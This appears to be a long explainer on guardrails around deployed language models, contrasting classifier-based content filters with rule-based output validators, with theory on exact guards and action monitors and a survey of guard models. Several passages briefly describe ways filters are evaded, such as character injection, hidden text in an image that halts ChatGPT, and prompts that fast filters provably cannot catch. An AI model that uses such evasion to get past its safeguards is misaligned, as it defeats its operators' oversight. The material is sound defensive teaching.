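# Content filters and output validators: two kinds of external guardrail in deployed language-model products

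## What guardrails are and where they sit around a language model

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes which piece is likely to come next based on the text so far, adds a piece, and repeats. Companies that build products on such models, from customer-service desks to coding tools, usually add guardrails. A guardrail is a check outside the model that inspects its input, output or actions and can block them, change them or call the model again.

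Some guardrails are content filters, which judge what a text means or reveals, such as whether it contains a racist insult. They usually rely on a trained classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort texts into classes. Other guardrails are output validators, which use fixed rules to test whether an output has a required form, and can detect errors such as a missing bracket.

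### The parts of a product

Suppose an online shop runs a support assistant that answers customers' complaints. The shop's developers write standing instructions, often called the system prompt, that specify what the model may promise and what form its answers must take. The model receives these instructions and the customer's message as a single sequence of tokens, which are units of text, often parts of words, that it reads and writes one at a time. A conventional program around the model collects the message, joins it to the instructions, calls the model and determines what happens to the text that comes back.

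OpenAI's tutorial *How to implement LLM guardrails* (2023) shows the whole arrangement in a short piece of code. The main model has a one-sentence system prompt. The guardrail is a second model call, which returns "allowed" if the user's question is about cats or dogs and "not_allowed" otherwise. A function in the surrounding program, rather than the main model, controls what reaches the user, and it returns a canned sentence if the question is about horses.

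The shop needs more than a friendly paragraph, because other software has to act on the answer. So the instructions ask for a ticket in JSON, a text format for data made of named fields, lists, numbers and strings (a string is a run of characters in quotation marks):

```json
{
  "reply": "I'm sorry your kettle arrived cracked. We will refund the full price.",
  "category": "damaged_item",
  "order_number": "A-20417",
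  "refund_amount": 34.50
}
```

The customer reads the reply, and the shop's software sorts the ticket by category, looks up the purchase by order number and passes the refund amount to the payment system. The developers define what the software accepts in a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields, types and limits that data must have. Their schema requires all four fields. The category must be one of `delivery`, `damaged_item`, `return`, `billing` and `other`; the order number must be a letter, a hyphen and five digits; and the refund must be a number from 0 to 200.

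### The path of one request

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The program can check this message before the model runs. The AWS documentation page *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes how one commercial system does this. The service checks the message against all of the developer's configured policies in parallel to reduce delay. If it finds a violation, it returns a prepared message, discards the model call and does not charge for that call.

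A developer can also start the model and the input check together, as OpenAI's tutorial does, and discard the answer if the input fails the check. This saves time but wastes some model calls. It is a poor choice when the model can take actions as well as write text. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide to building agents (models that call other software, known as tools), advises developers to finish the input check first when starting the main agent would be too expensive or risky.

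The model then writes its answer token by token, and many products show the words to the user as they appear. A check at this stage has to work on unfinished text. *FreoStream* (2026) describes this formally. At step $t$, the guardrail takes the user's request $x$, the tokens already written $y_{<t}$ and the newest token $y_t$, and returns a judgement (safe or unsafe) and an action (continue or block). It has no access to later tokens, so it may have to judge "You should kill" before the model completes the sentence as "You should kill the background process and restart the app".

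Holding text back briefly eases the problem. The guardrail around *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, can collect tokens until a sentence ends, check the sentence and then forward it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes. By default, the service holds each chunk of the reply until it has scanned it. In asynchronous mode, it sends chunks immediately, scans them in the background and cuts the reply off when it finds a violation, by which time the user may have read some of it. The service cannot mask personal data in this mode, presumably because the data may already be on the user's screen when the scan detects it.

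Streaming doesn't help much with the shop's ticket, because the payment system can't use half a JSON object. But the program can control the format while the model is writing by using constrained decoding, which blocks, at each step, every token that would break the required format.

Once the answer is complete, the program can check all of it. AWS's service returns the reply unchanged if it finds no problem; otherwise it substitutes a prepared message or masks the sensitive parts. OpenAI's tutorial has a model score the reply from 1 to 5 against written criteria and blocks anything at 3 or above. If the reply is supposed to be JSON, a validator can also parse it at this stage. If validation fails, the program can use a retry loop, which asks the model again with the validation error added.

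A check can also sit directly in front of the software that acts on the result, where developers can easily leave a gap. In OpenAI's agent software, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer. A reception agent might hand the kettle complaint to a refund agent, which calls the payment system and then leaves a third agent to write to the customer. Neither the input nor the output guardrail would cover the payment. OpenAI therefore tells developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect. For actions such as cancelling an order, its software can also pause the run until a person approves.

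Microsoft's cloud platform has four places where a guardrail can act: the user's input, an agent's proposed tool call, the tool's response, and the final output. A setting at one place does not carry over to the others. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, a developer gives an agent a guardrail that scans only the user's messages and the final output for violence. That guardrail replaces the underlying model's own, and nothing scans the tool calls or the tools' responses.

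Every check costs time. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, add up the delay for a product that sends text to an external filter on each side of the model:

$$L = P + M + R + 2N$$

Here $L$ is the total delay, $P$ and $R$ are the times for the prompt filter and the response filter, $M$ is the model's time, and $N$ is the network delay for one filter. They cite measurements from 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for different guard models, which are language models trained or instructed to act as content filters. Running the prompt filter alongside the model replaces the first two terms with the larger of the two. Checking a short JSON ticket against a schema takes negligible time by comparison.

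### Outside the model, not trained into it

A model with no external guardrail may still refuse a request because of its training. Refusals most often come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train the model towards answers that human raters prefer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes such safeguards as "baked into the model parameters", the numbers that training sets. It groups content filters separately, with tools for monitoring and control during use.

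A customer may not notice the difference between a model's refusal and a message blocked by a filter, since the two can read alike. The difference is large for developers, who can run ten thousand old messages through a filter and count its mistakes without calling the model. They can also replace the filter without changing the model. Changing trained behaviour means modifying the model, which *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes as costly after deployment. An external guardrail also works with more than one model, as *SaplingGuard* (2026), a study of guardrails for adolescent users, points out.

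Easy replacement has a drawback when the vendor controls it. AWS periodically and automatically updates the models behind its filters, so a filter that passed the shop's tests in March may behave differently in May. AWS recommends that customers keep testing.

A guardrail also works only on the text that the program passes to it. Most examine a single prompt, a single reply, or one prompt and its reply together, and *SaplingGuard* argues that this is not enough when the risk depends on the earlier conversation or on who the user is. For example, "How many of these can I take?" is a routine question about allergy tablets, but it is alarming if the previous message was about wanting to die.

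Khatri and colleagues object that an external guard has no access to the model's internal computation, so the defender has only the same inputs and outputs as the attacker. They cite attacks such as character injection, which disguises text with unusual characters and has evaded some commercial filters up to 100% of the time. They propose a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and runs in under a millisecond. A business that rents its model over the internet normally has no access to those activations, so it can't use the classifier. They also tested it only on Llama-3.1-8B, so developers can't assume it will work on other models.

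Developers also cannot safely rely on training alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a crowd-sourcing effort that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, each of which made a model break its developer's rules. The report recommends layering defences by combining a safety-trained model with input and output filters and monitoring.

### Two kinds of check, two questions

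A word list would pass the message "People like you should be kept out of decent shops" because it contains no banned word, so a hate-speech filter has to judge the meaning. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes a working system in which classification models grade each prompt and reply as safe, low, medium or high in four harm categories: violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. A harm category is a class of content that a filter looks for, and each has its own written definition. The filter treats a text as a violation if its grade is at or above a threshold, which is medium by default.

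A personal-data filter checks text for information that identifies a person, such as a name, address or account number. This information is often called PII, and Microsoft offers a filter that searches the model's replies for it. If the assistant answered the kettle complaint by quoting another customer's address, the shop would have to stop the reply even if it were polite and its JSON had no errors.

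Output validators are more literal. *Validating Outputs*, a tutorial by the model developer Cohere and the makers of the checking package Guardrails AI, gives an example in which a model had to turn a doctor's note about a rash into JSON. The schema allowed four values for the affected area: Head, Face, Neck and Chest. The model returned "Face & Head", which most human readers would have accepted, but the validator rejected it. The program sent the error back to the model, which then returned "Face". The record was now valid but omitted the head, although the doctor's note put the rash on "face & hair". The schema couldn't catch the omission because its rules covered only the form of the output.

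A Python syntax check is narrower still. It tests whether Python's parser can read a text as a program. `print("Refund sent"` fails because it has no closing parenthesis, but `refund = price * 100` passes even if the shop meant to refund only the price.

A content filter checks whether text is acceptable to say, while an output validator checks whether the next program can use it. Passing one check is no evidence of passing the other. The model's reply to the kettle ticket could insult the customer in valid JSON, or it could apologise politely but give the refund as "thirty-four fifty", which the payment system cannot read. Anyone building guardrails has to decide which kind of check each requirement needs.

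Published sources do not consistently separate content filters from output validators. OpenAI's tutorial uses "guardrail" as a generic term and lists moderation and syntax checks together. Cohere classes profanity and personal-data checks as validation, while *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI systems, includes tools that enforce text patterns and grammars in a taxonomy of content safety filters. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) defines guardrails as rule-based or symbolic mechanisms, which on a strict reading would exclude Microsoft's guardrails because they rely on classification models.

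Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, defines output filtering broadly enough to cover both methods, as a layer between model and user that blocks or modifies content using a separate classifier, the model itself or fixed rules. Toolkits also often bundle the two kinds. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, warn that many of the "validators" in such toolkits are themselves learned models, and so make mistakes. A buyer therefore learns very little from the claim that a product "has guardrails" until the seller lists the checks, the text each one works on and the method it uses.

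### Counting a check's mistakes

A check can go wrong in two directions. A false positive is a permitted text that the check flags, and a false negative is a forbidden text that it lets through. Suppose the shop takes 1,000 customer messages, has its staff mark 50 of them as abusive, and runs its filter over the lot:

| | Filter flags it | Filter lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 40 | 10 (false negatives) | 50 |
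| Acceptable | 20 (false positives) | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of forbidden texts that a check catches, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are forbidden, here 40 of 60, or about 67%. The filter classified 970 of 1,000 messages correctly, which is only slightly better than the 950 that a filter would get right by never flagging anything.

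A classifier's scores depend heavily on the test. Khatri and colleagues' classifier reached 84.1% precision and 81.4% recall on BeaverTails, a public collection of question-and-answer pairs with 14 harm categories. It missed nearly one in five harmful texts, and about one in six of the texts it flagged were harmless. The same design reached 99.7% precision and 98.5% recall on part of another collection, WildJailbreak, but the researchers had kept only the plainly worded requests and left out the disguised ones.

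Whether false positives or false negatives matter more depends on the product. OpenAI's tutorial weighs the annoyance that false positives cause customers against the lasting harm that false negatives can do to a business. For the shop, a false positive may mean blocking a customer who swore while making a legitimate complaint about a cracked kettle.

The same terms apply to validators, but their errors usually come from the rule itself, not from how it is checked. For example, the shop's schema requires an order number, which a customer asking about delivery times before buying does not have. The validator will reject every accurate ticket for that question until somebody changes the schema, and a retry loop may make this worse by leading the model to invent an order number.

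## Deciding whether a requirement needs a filter or a validator

A developer usually receives a requirement in ordinary words, such as that the assistant must be polite, must not quote card numbers, or must not refund more than the customer paid. To choose a check, the developer first rewrites the requirement as a set of forbidden outputs, then asks whether a program could decide without error whether any given text is in the set. If it could, an output validator is the right check. If deciding this depends on what the text means, whether it is true, or what it will cause, the requirement needs a content filter, and the developer has to state how many mistakes are tolerable.

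Rewriting the requirements shows that some are vague. "The category must be one of five values" describes a set, but "The reply must be polite" doesn't, because two staff members may disagree about whether "As we explained in our last message, the deadline has passed" is polite. Definitions and examples will narrow the disagreement, but somebody still has to apply them to each new sentence.

If it's unclear whether a program could check a requirement, the developer can try writing the test as a short function and running it on the most awkward examples colleagues can invent. A programmer can permanently fix any wrong result in the test for the list of categories, but each fix to a politeness test causes new mistakes. For example, a ban on "obviously" removes "You obviously didn't read the instructions", but it also removes "You obviously took good care of it".

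### When an exact check exists

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) proved where the boundary lies for an idealised model that can produce any finite text. They call the set of forbidden outputs a policy and represent a guardrail as a "guard", a program that takes a prompt and an output and always finishes with a verdict of block or pass. A guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both. Soundness or permissiveness alone is trivial to achieve, by blocking or passing everything.

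They prove that an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. A set of texts is decidable if some program, given any text, always stops, however slowly, and correctly answers whether the text is in the set. For example, the texts that contain the word "guarantee" form a decidable set, since a program can read through each text and look for the word.

The standard example of an undecidable set, from Alan Turing's work in the 1930s, is the set of computer programs that eventually stop when given their own text as input. Suppose a program H could always determine whether a program belongs to this set. A programmer could then write a program D that passes its input to H, runs forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D receives its own text, H's output about D is wrong either way, so H cannot exist. Running a program and waiting is not a reliable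 test, because a program still running after a year may stop a minute later.

One half of the theorem is immediate. If the policy is decidable, the guard can run the deciding program on each output and block whatever the program finds in the set. For the other half, Amer and colleagues assume that an exact guard exists and turn it into a deciding program for the policy:

1. Take any text $w$ and ask whether the policy forbids it.
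2. The guard needs a prompt as well as an output, so search for a prompt that can lead to $w$. Go through all pairs of a prompt and a random seed in a fixed order, run the model on each pair, and stop at the first that yields $w$. The search always ends, because the model can produce every text.
3. Give the guard this prompt together with $w$. Since the guard is exact, it blocks $w$ if the policy forbids it and passes $w$ otherwise.
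4. The verdict answers the question in step 1. The same steps work for every $w$, so the policy is decidable.

Therefore, no exact guard exists for an undecidable policy, even if the guard is a language model, because a language model is also a program. Every guard for such a policy is wrong about infinitely many texts. If it were wrong about only finitely many, a programmer could make it exact by listing them as exceptions. A sound guard errs only by blocking permitted texts, so it must block infinitely many of them.

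Adding randomness doesn't help, because for any randomized guard there is some text on which it gives the wrong verdict with probability at least one half. Amer and colleagues also prove that if a policy forbids infinitely many texts, no algorithm can take the code of an arbitrary guard and determine whether it is sound. Buyers therefore can't have a universal test for guardrails, though a vendor may still be able to prove that one particular guard is sound.

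### Phrases, arithmetic and programs

A program can always decide whether a text contains a phrase from a banned list. A finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one character at a time, can do this in one step per character. It can also take a little context into account, for example by forbidding "guarantee" unless "period" comes next. A finite automaton cannot check whether brackets match, because the number of open brackets can grow without limit, but a slightly more powerful kind of program can. JSON's syntax is nested in the same way, so a program can check it exactly.

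By contrast, no program can block every false statement of arithmetic and pass every true one. Any calculator can check that 34.50 + 4.99 = 39.49, but testing one number after another can't confirm a statement about all numbers, such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes". Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no machine can list all the true sentences of arithmetic with addition and multiplication. If the sentences use only addition, a program can decide which are true. Programs can therefore enforce some requirements about truth, and the shop's refund totals are easy to check.

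Requirements about what a program does when it runs are undecidable too. Suppose the shop wants to block any generated program that would delete a customer's record. For any program $e$, we can write a new program that runs $e$ without letting it change any records, then deletes a record if $e$ stops. The new program is harmful exactly when $e$ stops. A guard that could correctly classify every program as harmful or harmless from its text would therefore solve Turing's halting problem, which is impossible. This is a version of Rice's theorem of 1953, and it applies to every policy based only on what programs do, unless the policy forbids all programs or none.

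A time limit can make such a policy decidable. For example, a checker can determine whether a program deletes a record within its first 10,000 steps by running it for that many steps in an isolated copy of the system. Restricting the program's format doesn't make the policy decidable if the format still allows any computation, so code that parses correctly may still do harm.

Amer and colleagues extend the argument to messages that lead a reader to do something harmful, but only for an imaginary reader who carries out any encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They state that this is not a theorem about persuasion. It also doesn't prove that filters for hate speech or self-harm must make mistakes. Perfection is still too much to expect from those filters, because people disagree about which texts belong in these categories, and nobody has written a program that matches their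 judgement on every text.

### What the theorem leaves open

The program around the shop's assistant limits the length of its replies, so the set of forbidden outputs is finite. Every finite set is decidable, because a program can contain a list of its members. An exact guard therefore exists for any well-defined policy.

A program could decide the policy for texts up to a fixed length by looking each one up in a list, but the developer would have to write the list, and there are $27^{200}$, or about $10^{286}$, texts of 200 characters made from the letters a to z and the space. Amer and colleagues also prove that for an undecidable policy, no algorithm can take any length limit and produce a program that decides the policy correctly up to that limit. But the theorem does not rule out an exact guard for one particular limit, or even show that such a guard would need a lot of computation.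 A seller who cites the theorem to explain why a customer-service filter misses insults is therefore overstating what it proves.

The theorem also takes no account of how often each text occurs. A guard might be wrong about infinitely many texts that the model almost never writes. For any distribution of outputs and any small positive $\delta$, some finite set of texts has total probability above $1-\delta$. A guard that passes the permitted members of this set and blocks everything else is sound, and it blocks a permitted output with probability below $\delta$. A shop that lets its assistant choose only among 300 approved replies has built a crude version of this guard. The theorem therefore sets no minimum average error, but a low average gives little protection against a user who deliberately searches for mistakes.

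A prompt filter's speed can also limit what it catches. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that if time-lock puzzles exist, then for some models an attacker can write harmful prompts that no filter significantly faster than the model can tell from innocent ones. Time-lock puzzles are a cryptographic device that hides information so that nobody can recover it without a set amount of computing time. If they exist, no method of building fast prompt filters can work for every model. The paper acknowledges that the model in its proof may behave in a contrived way, so the result does not show that fast filters fail on the models businesses use.

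In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) extended Gödel's reasoning to AI systems to prove that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. NIST, the US standards agency where Vassilev works, announced the result in June 2026 and recommends a constant search for new attacks, regular updates and preparations for quick recovery. This advice is sensible for filters, but the proof doesn't undermine exact checks on outputs, because a validator that blocks the word "guarantee" does so whatever the prompt.

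For requirements about meaning or effect, Amer and colleagues recommend replacing "never" with a tolerated error rate, under a stated pattern of use and against a stated adversary. They also want the policy to name who reviews the mistakes. For the shop's rule on politeness, this might read:

> In a monthly sample of replies to ordinary customers, the filter misses at most 5% of the replies that two trained reviewers both mark as rude, and flags at most 0.5% of the rest. In conversations where testers try to provoke rudeness, it misses at most 15% of rude replies. The customer-service manager reviews disputed cases.

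The numbers are a business decision and can't be derived mathematically. Once the shop has written them down, it can measure whether a filter meets them.

### Watching actions instead of reading text

It may not be possible to tell from a program's text whether it will ever delete a record, but a check that runs alongside the program can prevent every deletion. Amer and colleagues call such a check a monitor. Before each action, the monitor evaluates the sequence of actions so far together with the next one, and either allows the next action or stops the program.

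The program in the earlier example runs $e$ and deletes a record if $e$ stops. A guard that reads the program's text has to predict whether $e$ will stop, but the monitor does not. If $e$ runs forever, the program never reaches the deletion and the monitor never intervenes. If $e$ stops, the program requests the deletion and the monitor blocks it. The monitor therefore prevents the deletion without stopping any program that would have stayed harmless.

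In general, an exact monitor exists if and only if a program can decide which sequences of actions are forbidden. The sequence matters because steps that look harmless on their own can add up to a violation. If a kettle cost 34.50 and the assistant issues two refunds of 20.00, each is below the order value but together they exceed it. A monitor that keeps a running total blocks the second refund. This gives a theoretical reason for OpenAI's advice to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect.

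The guarantee holds only if someone has specified the harmful actions precisely and the monitor can see every action and stop it before it takes effect. For example, if the assistant can also issue store credit through a different system, a monitor on the payment system will not detect it.

The advantage also disappears when the harm is in a text that the program sends. A monitor can detect that the assistant is about to email a customer, but to block insulting emails it must judge the message before it goes out, and a filter faces the same problem. Similarly, a program may use only ordinary operations to write a file whose contents cause harm. If another program later acts on that file, a monitor around the second program can still stop the harmful action.

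### Sorting the support assistant's requirements

The table applies the procedure to eleven requirements for the shop's assistant.

| Requirement | What decides it | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| The category is one of the five allowed values | The characters in one field | Validator |
| The reply has at most 600 characters | Its length | Validator |
| The reply never contains the word "guarantee" | Its characters | Validator |
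| The reply promises nothing beyond the shop's terms | Its meaning | Filter |
| The reply has a polite tone | Its meaning, and how readers take it | Filter |
| The reply contains no card number | A pattern of digits, and what the digits refer to | Validator for the pattern, filter for the rest |
| The order belongs to the customer who is writing | The order number and the shop's records | Validator with access to the records |
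| The refund does not exceed the order value | The amount, the order record and earlier refunds | Validator in front of the payment system |
| Any statement about stock is true | The sentence's meaning and the stock records | Filter for free text; validator if stock has its own field |
| The reply gives no dangerous advice, such as gluing a cracked kettle | What a reader might do with it | Filter |
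| The assistant cancels no order without a person's approval | The requested action and the approval record | Validator in front of the cancellation tool |

Card numbers, like much personal data, are a mixed case. A program can apply an exact rule to find every run of 16 digits that satisfies the checksum built into card numbers, but deciding whether those digits are a card number takes judgement. About one in ten random 16-digit numbers also satisfies the checksum, so the program will flag some parcel numbers. It will also miss card numbers spelled out in words.

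The refund rule needs a few lines of code that look up the order and compare the refund with the price, because the price is in the order record, not in the ticket. The schema only limits refunds to the range from 0 to 200, so it would allow a refund of 180.00 on a kettle that cost 34.50. The comparison is exact, but it relies on the order record. If a member of staff entered the wrong price, the validator will enforce the wrong price.

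Stock is harder to check because the model can express the same claim in many ways. "The blue one is back", "You're in luck" and "We should be able to send it tomorrow" all imply that the kettle is available, and only a check that can interpret meaning can compare them with the warehouse records. The developer can avoid much of the problem by changing the output format so that the model fills in a product code. The surrounding program then looks up the stock level and uses a fixed template for the sentence about availability. The model may still mention stock in its free-text reply, so that reply needs a filter.

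This technique works for other requirements too. Amer and colleagues point out that how someone specifies a policy can determine whether exact enforcement is possible. Moving a fact from prose into a field often lets the developer compare two values instead of judging whether a statement is true. This doesn't work for politeness, because asking the model to fill in `"polite": true` would only give the developer another claim to check.

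### An exact rule that does harm

Exact checks take little compute and are easy to test, so developers can be tempted to replace a requirement about meaning with a simple rule about characters. OpenAI's ChatGPT is a well-documented example. In April 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that the chatbot had said Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, was found guilty in a bribery case involving a company linked to the country's central bank. Hood had worked for the company, but his lawyers said he had reported the bribes, and he never faced charges.

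Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) describes what followed. Hood threatened to sue, and OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. By mid-2023 ChatGPT was cutting its replies short when his name came up. In November 2024 users found it did the same with "David Mayer", and soon afterwards with Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. A hard-coded filter was stopping the model's output before it reached the user, whatever the context. Developers using the model through OpenAI's programming interface could still get the names.

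The press called the block on Brian Hood's name a filter, but it worked by a fixed rule, as a validator does. The requirement was presumably "make no false statements about this man", which depends on whether a statement is true. The rule used instead was closer to "never write this name". A program can enforce that rule perfectly, and a test of whether it blocked the name would have found no errors. But the rule didn't meet the requirement, because it blocked the true statement that Hood had exposed bribery and would have allowed a false story that called him only "the mayor who used to work at the banknote printer".

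The rule also caused problems for other people. Ars Technica points out that a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Attackers could also exploit the rule. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, hid the name in faint print in a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture. A website owner could use the same trick to prevent ChatGPT from reading a page.

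The New York Times' *Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?* (2024) describes David Mayer, a theatre professor in Manchester who spent his last years with frozen payments and disrupted travel because a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had once used the same name as an alias. OpenAI would not say whether this was related to ChatGPT's block on the name. It said a tool had mistakenly flagged the name for privacy protection, and it removed the name from the filter. Turley, a law professor about whom ChatGPT had invented a harassment accusation, told the newspaper that it was chilling to be falsely accused and then "effectively erased".

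OpenAI's reason for blocking each of the other names is less certain. Ars Technica attributes the list to complaints about invented claims. But Zittrain said he had never asked for a block, and Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation, was not on the list. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* dismissed the explanation as speculation. Benj Edwards, the Ars Technica reporter, replied in the comments that OpenAI had not disputed his account.

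GitHub's programming assistant Copilot had a similar problem with a much longer list. According to NYU's *Banned*, the computer scientist Brendan Dolan-Gavitt found that Copilot contained 1,170 banned words, stored in encoded form. The list included offensive terms, but also "Israel", "Palestine", "liberal" and "socialist". In the GitHub discussion *Copilot stops working on gender*, users complained that it stopped working on code that contained "gender" or "sex", words that appear in many ordinary forms and databases. One user reported this as a bug because it was undocumented, although Copilot was applying the list correctly.

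Amer and colleagues argue that developers should count what a rule blocks as part of its safety record, since a blocked reply may contain a warning that somebody needed. For the shop, this means testing a validator against the original requirement as well as its own rule. The ban on "guarantee" will pass every test of whether the code finds the word, but when staff run it on a few hundred real replies, they may find that it blocks "Your guarantee doesn't cover a cracked base, so please stop using the kettle" and allows "You'll definitely have it by Friday".

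## Setting up a filter for hate speech, violence and other harmful content

To set up a content filter for the shop's support chat, the developer defines the harm categories, chooses a classifier, decides which text to give it, works out what its scores mean, and assigns an action to each category.

### Writing the definitions

A good definition settles borderline cases before they come up. "No abuse" leaves open what to do with a customer who swears about a kettle, or one who repeats what a rude courier said. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends writing a policy in four parts: instructions, definitions of key terms, criteria for violating and permitted content, and short examples near the boundary. The guide is for a model that takes a written policy as input, but the same structure helps staff who label test messages. The shop's policy on customers' messages might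 read:

```
INSTRUCTIONS
Return 1 if the message abuses a person, otherwise 0.

DEFINITIONS
Abuse: an insult, slur or threat of harm aimed at a person or group.

VIOLATES (1)
- Insults a member of staff, a courier or another customer.
- Threatens to hurt anyone.

The filter labels a message SAFE (0) when the customer swears about a product, a delivery or the company, repeats abuse they received, or threatens to sue or leave a bad review.

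EXAMPLES
"This bloody kettle is rubbish": 0
"Your driver called me an idiot": 0
"Your driver is an idiot": 1
"Refund me or I'll come and find you": 1
```

OpenAI advises developers to avoid words such as "usually" and to state which rule takes precedence when two conflict. This policy still lacks an order of precedence. "Your driver is an idiot and he called me a liar" contains both an insult and a report of abuse, and the shop presumably wants the rule on insults to take precedence.

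In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) measured how much this kind of detail matters by giving general-purpose models posts from the social network Bluesky with different amounts of moderation policy. With only the labels and their short descriptions, the models flagged far more posts than human reviewers did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the share of posts flagged and raised every model's F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, by up to 25%. The size of the gain is uncertain because only about 27 of the 1,000 randomly chosen posts broke the rules.

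### Choosing a classifier

The cheapest design to run is a small encoder, a language model that turns text into numbers instead of continuing it. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, describe one with 0.3 billion parameters. It works as follows:

1. The program joins the names of the categories to the text, with a marker in front of each name.
2. The encoder turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each vector depends on all the other tokens, earlier and later, so the vector at the marker for "violence" reflects the text as well as the category's name.
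3. A small network converts the vector at each marker into a single number $s$.
4. The program converts each $s$ into a score $p$ between 0 and 1, and reports every harm category that scores at least 0.5:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

For example, $s = 2$ gives a score of 0.88 and $s = -1$ gives 0.27. Each category has its own score, so a text can fall into several at once. In a single pass, GLiGuard classifies a text as safe or unsafe and checks it for 14 harm categories and 11 kinds of jailbreak (an attempt to trick a model into breaking its rules). On one graphics processor, it took 26 milliseconds to check a 64-token text, while a guard model with 8 billion parameters took 426.

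GLiGuard often makes mistakes because of single words. For example, it classed "If I don't burn it down, I'm set back years financially" as non-violent crime. It also missed harmful requests wrapped in long fictional stories. A developer can leave categories out of the input without retraining the model, but Zaratiana and colleagues list tests on other sets of categories as future work. A developer who adds a category therefore needs to test it first.

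Guard models such as Meta's Llama Guard instead write their verdict as text. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the template for Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters. The program fills in a list of unsafe categories and the conversation, then asks the model to assess only the last message. The model writes `safe`, or `unsafe` followed on a second line by the codes of the violated categories, such as `S10` for hate. Because "unsafe" contains "safe", a program that searches the verdict for "safe" will pass everything. The wrapper in Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* avoids this by searching for "unsafe".

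That wrapper returns no numerical score, but a developer who runs the model can get one. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and Microsoft's catalogue page for an earlier version, *Llama Guard 3 8B*, describes using the first token's probability as the score for "unsafe". The developer can then apply a threshold to that score.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard labels text as safe, unsafe or controversial. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines controversial texts as those whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application. The Qwen team trained a strict and a lenient classifier on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, and labelled a training text controversial when the two disagreed. The same model can then serve a children's learning app that treats controversial texts as unsafe and a crime writer's assistant that treats them as safe.

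A guard model's speed depends partly on how much text it writes. In Zaratiana and colleagues' measurements, the 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma was faster than the much smaller Qwen3Guard models because it wrote only "Yes" or "No".

Llama Guard's categories are ordinary text in its prompt, so a developer can edit them, but the model may not follow the edits well. On the random Bluesky posts, Majumdar and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.14 for Llama Guard, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was made from. Supplying Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap. Training on one set of categories had apparently made the model worse at applying another.

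A reasoning model is the most flexible option. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard comes in versions with 20 and 120 billion parameters, and the developer supplies a policy like the shop's with each request. The model writes out its reasoning, then gives a label in whatever format the policy specifies, such as a single digit or a JSON object with the violated rule's number and a short rationale. The developer can change the policy by editing its text, whereas a conventional classifier would have to be retrained, as OpenAI points out. In its guide, OpenAI suggests 400 to 600 tokens per policy and warns that putting several policies in one prompt slightly reduces accuracy.

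OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes three drawbacks of gpt-oss-safeguard. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it, it needs a lot of time and computing power, and its written reasoning may contain invented content, including rules that are not in the policy. The reasoning helps a reviewer find the relevant rule, but the reviewer still has to read the message.

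| | GLiGuard | Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.3 billion | 0.6 to 12 billion | 20 or 120 billion |
| Speed | Tens of milliseconds | About half a second for Qwen3Guard's 8-billion version | Slower, since it reasons first |
| New categories | Edit the labels, then test them | Edit the prompt, with doubtful results | Edit the policy |
| Explanation | A score per category | Category codes | A rationale, which may be wrong |

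Some newer models fall between these designs. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard model with a fast mode, a slow mode and a built-in policy of more than 80 risk types. Operators can narrow, extend or replace this policy at run time.

OpenAI combines small classifiers with a reasoning model. The classifiers pick out content that may be relevant, and the reasoning model examines only that content. The classifiers need high recall because the reasoning model never receives anything they miss. A company with a thousand messages a day may not need the classifiers. It could run the reasoning model on every message, revise the policy each week, and train a small classifier only if traffic grows.

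### Choosing what the classifier receives

A filter can check the customer's message, the assistant's reply, or both. Meta tells developers to leave the reply out when checking the message, but they must include the message when checking the reply because it provides context. For example, the reply "Yes, mix them and leave the lid on" is safe if the customer asked about pancake batter but dangerous if they asked about cleaning products.

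Short messages have the same problem. GLiGuard classed the harmless fragment "Her email inbox." as a privacy violation. Zaratiana and colleagues also found test examples such as "Yes, that is the one" that annotators had labelled unsafe based on a longer conversation. No classifier could reproduce that label from the fragment alone. If the shop's filter has room for the last few turns, the developer should include them.

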